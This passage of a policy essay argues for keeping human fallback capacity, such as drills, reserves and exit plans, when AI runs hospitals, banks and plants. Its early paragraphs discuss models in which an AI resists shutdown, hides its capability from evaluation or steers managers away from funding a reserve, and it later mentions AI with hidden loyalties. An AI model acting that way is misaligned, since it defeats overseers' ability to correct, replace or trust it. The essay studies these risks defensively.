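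*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a harsher result, using a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI gains at least as much from fighting as from cooperating, the only stable outcome is that people try to shut it down and it fights. According to the paper, an AI that expects an imminent shutdown may also have more reason to fight. This counts more against sudden, secret plans to switch AI off than against a hospital working without AI one day a month. Regular practice gives an AI no new reason to expect a shutdown on any particular day, and skills spread over thousands of hospitals offer no single target. An ordinary reserve can therefore survive an attack much more easily than a nuclear one.

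These models show when an AI would have a reason to act, but not whether any real system has such aims. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. Bentham's Bulldog observes that current systems lack consistent preferences over time, which would make a long campaign against a reserve less likely. Testing may not resolve the question for future systems. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, evaluation fails to reveal an AI's capability exactly when people would halt the AI if they knew how capable it was.

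An AI that wanted to prevent reversal might only need to advise managers that the reserve was a waste of money. An honest AI might give the same advice, because in most years it would be true. Managers can't tell from the recommendation which kind of AI they have, so they should get advice on the size of the reserve from another source.

### Misuse of the power to reverse

People can abuse the ability to take functions back from AI. Suppose a president has the authority to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The president could shut down the systems used by courts, newspapers and opposition parties but let the security services keep theirs. The order would look like a return to human control, but it would leave one group with far more power than the rest.

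*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes how control over advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Company heads or officials might demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds, then use them to develop autonomous weapons or hack into those the armed forces already have. They would need few human workers, so fewer people could refuse or warn others. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, share the most advanced systems among more parties, and audit those systems for hidden loyalties.

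A government that has the right to replace an AI can also replace one that refuses unlawful orders. Whoever was right in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers made it easier to avoid the limits Anthropic had set.

One safeguard is to divide the authority. Suppose one official can order a reversal, and would do so in 90 percent of justified cases and 20 percent of cases where a leader wants it for personal gain. If three of five institutions must agree instead, and each decides independently with those same probabilities, they approve 99 percent of the justified reversals and about 6 percent of the abusive ones. The benefit disappears if the leader appoints all five, and five institutions may take days to decide when an outage can be tolerated for only an hour. A local manager could therefore be allowed to suspend one failing system immediately.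 A national shutdown could require wider agreement, apply equally to the people ordering it, and expire unless they renew it.

The human reserve can make a coup harder. An army that needs thousands of soldiers, or a tax office that needs thousands of clerks, gives many people the chance to refuse an unlawful order. Reserve staff can refuse only if they answer to their own institutions and not to whoever controls the switch from AI back to humans.

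## Rules that require a fallback and what a fallback costs

Dividing the authority to take work back from AI makes that power harder to abuse, but it does not ensure that anyone can do the work. Airline pilots must regularly prove that they can fly to keep carrying passengers. Few rules require similar proof from people whose work AI has taken over. Most require a plan or a named overseer, which costs much less than keeping people in practice.

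### Exit plans for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the technology services they buy, including AI. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit strategy in case the supplier fails, the quality declines or the contract ends. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

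A bank in the EU that rents its payment-screening model must plan how to remove the service and its data from the supplier and move both to another supplier or back in-house. Its contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period. The Pentagon had this kind of transition period when it replaced Anthropic.

The bank must test its exit plan "sufficiently" for its size and risk, but the exit rules don't define what counts as passing. It must also test every system that supports its critical functions at least once a year. Most of the tests that DORA lists, such as vulnerability scans and source-code reviews, examine the technology. If the exit plan relied on analysts to screen payments, the bank would have to find out whether they still can, but if it planned to switch to another AI, it could comply without any analysts.

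As a last resort, supervisors can also order a firm to suspend or end its use of a supplier that they consider critical to the financial system. A bank may therefore have to carry out its exit plan on a date it did not choose.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more sectors but requires less. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including some that sort job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them "in a safe state". Its *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

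Neither article requires a check on whether the overseers could do the work themselves. The AI Act can even create a need for a fallback without requiring one. An organisation must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. Under these articles, a hospital would have to switch off such a system but need not have kept anyone who could do its work.

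The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the act that contains both articles.

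Many organisations could use the extra time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues more broadly, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, that such laws require oversight to be present without ensuring the capacity for it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes rules requiring overseers to show that they can override a system and to practise regularly without it.

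### Guidance for industrial plants

Advice for industry comes closer to addressing whether people can do the work, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment works.

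The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise operators to:

- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, including gauges and their own senses
- set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI
- make sure that every process using AI can revert to older automation or manual control
- add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency plans.

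CISA and its partners also suggest asking suppliers whether the equipment can run without a constant internet connection, and demanding the right to switch off its AI features. A plant that followed all this advice would be much better prepared than one that only appointed an overseer. But they do not say how often staff should practise, how quickly they should be able to take over, or who should check.

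| Rules | What an organisation needs | Proof that people can do the work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA's exit rules | A tested plan for leaving a supplier | Only if the plan relies on people | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers who can override and stop the system | None | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guidance on AI in industrial plants | A way back to older automation or manual control | Training, but no test | Voluntary |
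| Airline pilot checks | Pilots who pass regular tests | Yes | In force |

### Running for 72 hours without AI

One proposal would require organisations to demonstrate a human fallback before an AI runs a plant or hospital. Staff would have to operate it for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. AI has already controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, in a field test in Japan of a system from the engineering company Yokogawa.

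Chemical plants have separate safety systems that can shut equipment down within seconds, whatever the AI does. A drill would therefore test whether people can keep the plant running. Take a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, and suppose that an AI adjusts its settings and filters its alarms. In a simulator, the organisers could make the AI push the column too hard until its temperature and pressure start to swing. They would record four times:

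1. when the fault begins
2. when an operator notices it
3. when someone with the authority to do so switches the AI off
4. when the operators have the column steady within its normal limits.

If the operators take 12 minutes to notice a problem, 5 to decide what to do and 40 to steady the column, the recovery time is 57 minutes. That is too long for a plant that can tolerate only 30 minutes of unstable running. Better alarms would not fix this, because steadying the column alone takes 40 minutes. The operators need more practice at manual control, or the plant needs a safe way to pause.

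A hospital would also have to count how many patients its staff treated, how long urgent cases waited and what the staff missed. The AI could keep running during the drill with its findings hidden from the staff, and a doctor who wasn't taking part could compare its findings with theirs before patients went home. The hospital would then learn how well its staff work without the AI, while protecting patients from the staff's mistakes.

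A weakness of the proposal is that it tests staff before the AI arrives, when they still do the work every day and should pass easily. Their skills fade afterwards. The early test is useful as a baseline, but the plant has to repeat it for as long as it uses the AI, without warning and with recent recruits on shift. A few passes are also limited evidence. If ten crews take the test and all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A three-day drill also doesn't test whether people could carry on for months.

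DORA already requires selected financial firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. A regulator could also require them to run some of the services on those systems without AI.

### When a reserve is worth its cost

Drills, training and spare staff cost money every year, including the years when the AI works. A reserve is worth keeping when

p × L > C,

where p is the yearly chance of needing it, L is the loss it would avert and C is its yearly cost. American courts use a similar rule, named after the judge Learned Hand, to decide whether someone was negligent. As Htin explains it, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. A hospital without a cheap fallback could therefore face lawsuits as well as an outage.

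Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its screening model for several weeks, and such an outage would cost it $40 million. A reserve of 40 analysts would cut that loss by $25 million, to $15 million, so the reserve is worth 0.02 × $25 million, or $500,000 a year. If paying and training the analysts costs $600,000 a year, the bank should not keep all 40.

The bank might still keep some of the analysts. The first 20 would check the riskiest payments, so they might avert $20 million of the loss by themselves. That is worth $400,000 a year, and they cost $300,000. The other 20 also cost $300,000 but avert only another $5 million, which is worth $100,000 a year. The bank should apply the rule to each addition to its reserve, or it may reject a small reserve because a large one is too expensive.

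Nobody knows the value of p for most AI services, because they are new and their owners often keep failures private. Htin wants organisations to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, partly so that people can estimate such probabilities. Until then, managers can calculate how high p must be for a fallback to be worth its cost. The 20 analysts pay for themselves if p is above $300,000 / $20 million, or 1.5 percent, which is one failure in about 67 years. Most managers could say whether they expect failures more often than that, even if they couldn't give an exact figure.

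L should also include the cost of rebuilding a lost ability. That cost can be far higher than anyone expected when they let the ability go, as the United States found with plutonium pits.

### When several sectors fail together

A failure does less harm when other providers can still work. During the Irish cyberattack, private centres treated the most urgent radiotherapy patients because their own computers were unaffected. If the public and private centres had all relied on the same AI and it had failed, they could not have helped each other.

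Suppose hospitals, banks, freight companies, power companies and benefits offices all depend on AI. Each sector has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it for a week, and a reserve would cost each sector $4 million a year. A sector's reserve averts $100 million of harm if only that sector loses AI, but $500 million if all five lose it together, because nobody else can take over the work and the disruptions make one another worse.

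| Cause of failures | Yearly value of each sector's reserve | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Always separate | 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million | No |
| Half separate, half shared | 0.01 × $100 million + 0.01 × $500 million = $6 million | Yes |
| Always shared | 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million | Yes |

Each sector loses its AI equally often in all three rows, so a hospital could not tell from its own record of failures which row it was in. It would have to find out whether its suppliers use the same models and data centres as everyone else's.

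A reserve can also be useless if another sector fails at the same time. Doctors who can work without AI may still need electricity. If the power companies have no reserve, the hospitals' reserve prevents no harm when both sectors fail, and its value in the middle row falls from $6 million to $1 million. A hospital can't solve this by spending more on its own staff. Governments have a good reason to set requirements for power, water and communications first, since other fallbacks depend on them. Companies in these sectors also have too little reason to pay for a reserve, because much of the harm from an outage falls on their customers.

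### The price of practice in breast screening

Practising without AI can also harm patients, if the AI would have found something the doctor misses. A Swedish trial of breast screening, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, makes it possible to estimate that harm. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's scans. With it, the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans, so that most needed only one radiologist.

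Cancers found between screenings are called *interval cancers*. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of all known cancers, a total that includes interval cancers, and screening without AI found 73.8 percent. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and has its radiologists read 20 percent of the scans without AI. That is the share Park and colleagues tried in their simulation, which does not show that it would preserve enough skill. Across both groups, the trial recorded 775 cancers among 105,915 women, or 7.3 per 1,000. The 20,000 women in the unaided share would therefore have about 146 cancers, and the number that doctors would find later than they could have is

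(0.805 − 0.738) × 146 ≈ 10.

Other figures from the same trial lead to different estimates. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI. For 20,000 women, that means about 4 more interval cancers with unaided reading, though the uncertainty ranges from 6 fewer to 14 more. But screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a difference of 28 for 20,000 women.

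The estimates differ because a cancer that radiologists miss may not cause symptoms before the next screening. Such a cancer appears in neither count for the group without AI, which makes unaided reading look better than it was. Some of the 28 cancers might also never have harmed the women who had them, and finding those would have led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Ten is a reasonable middle figure for delayed cancers, but it can't be converted into a number of lives lost.

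Going back to screening without AI would probably reduce cancer detection less in some other programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which AI raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, about half the Swedish difference. In another study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4 percent.

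Reading scans without AI also takes more of the radiologists' time. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the group with AI and 109,692 in the group without it, or about 1.15 and 2.07 readings per woman. At those rates, reading 20,000 women's scans without AI would add roughly 18,400 readings. The programme would still need about a third fewer readings than with no AI at all.

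The cost rule also works when losses are measured in late cancer diagnoses instead of money. Suppose radiologists who never practised without the AI would find only 60 percent of cancers if they lost it, while those who practised would still find 73.8 percent. In a year without AI, practice would prevent about 100 late diagnoses among the programme's 732 cancers. But practice delays about 10 diagnoses in every ordinary year, so it is worthwhile only if the programme loses its AI for a whole year more often than about once in ten years. If outages last a month, practice would prevent only about eight late diagnoses each time, and it would do more harm than good even with an outage every year.

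Radiologists can practise without withholding the AI from anyone. They can record their own findings first, then look at the AI's and decide using both. This would also show them straight away what they had missed. Htin suggests a similar order for judges, who would enter their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. If two radiologists each made an extra unaided reading for 20,000 women, at 50 readings an hour, they would need 800 hours in total, or about half of one person's working year. Radiologists might search less carefully if they knew the AI would check afterwards, so the programme should still test them on old scans with known results.

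This lowers the burden of practice in breast screening enough to justify it even if long outages are rare. It works because a scan can be saved and read again. A colonoscopy is harder to repeat, and practice there may still leave patients worse off.

### Training people whom employers may not hire

Practice keeps today's experts ready, but a human reserve also needs new experts. Students who expect AI to take over a job may decide not to train for it, and a company that uses AI has less reason to hire beginners.

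If the number of people becoming programmers each year fell by 20 percent, and each programmer worked for 40 years, the profession would shrink by only about 5 percent in the first decade. But the decline would be slow to reverse. If a country decided in 2036 that it needed more programmers, the first extra graduates from a four-year degree would arrive in 2040. Those who had studied in the meantime might never have written a large program without help.

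Keeping a reserve of experts therefore requires jobs for beginners. Suppose that for three years a trainee costs a company $60,000 a year more than having AI do the same work, and then spends 20 years as a capable member of the reserve. The training costs $180,000, or $9,000 for each year in the reserve. That may be a good price for society, but the company loses its investment if a rival hires the trainee away, so every company would prefer to hire people someone else has trained. Public funding or a training levy on the whole industry could spread the cost.

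### Whether people would be worth returning to

This spending would be wasted if people were so much worse than AI that nobody would want them back. AI already scores much higher than people on some tests. On a set of doctoral-level science questions cited in the World Economic Forum essay, human experts get about 65 percent right. The best version of GPT-4 got 39 percent in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 gets about 94 percent. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74 percent on written diagnostic cases by themselves and 76 percent with GPT-4's help, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

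Written tests leave out much of what doctors and scientists do, but the objection doesn't depend on exact scores. AI will probably get further ahead of people, and a reserve that looks adequate today may look hopeless in ten years.

During an outage, people only have to do better than no service or whatever else is available, regardless of the AI's score. Radiologists without AI found 73.8 percent of cancers in the Swedish trial, while a programme that stopped screening would find none. Even if a future AI found 99 percent, radiologists would be just as useful as before when it failed.

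The gap matters much more when the AI still works but has a fault. If the AI normally gets 94 percent of cases right and people get 65 percent, taking the work back improves results only when the fault lowers the AI's accuracy by more than 29 points. In breast screening, a drop of 6.7 points would be enough. As the gap grows, fewer faults justify returning the work to people, so p falls. Practice on real cases also sacrifices more accuracy, with a loss of 29 points on each unaided case instead of 6.7. For some narrow tasks, the rule will eventually favour giving up the human reserve and paying for a second, independent AI.

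Some tasks done by AI have never been within human ability. Htin gives the example of an AI that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for human sight. No amount of practice would let a doctor take over, so if the hospital lost the AI, it could only return to the tests it used before. It should keep those tests available for as long as losing the AI would put patients at risk.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure of a fallback when people withdraw an AI because they no longer trust it. If an AI is secretly serving someone else's interests, being better at the job only lets it do more damage. A second AI may be no safer if its developers trained it the same way. People could then be a much better choice, even if they are slower and make more mistakes, at least for the most important decisions.

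The objection is therefore convincing for tasks that have several independent suppliers and results that are easy to check. It is much weaker for water, payments and emergency care, where a modest service is far better than none, so the people kept in reserve don't have to match the AI. For example, a hospital laboratory that plans to hand-test only the most urgent tenth of its samples can keep far fewer people trained for it than one that plans to hand-test them all.
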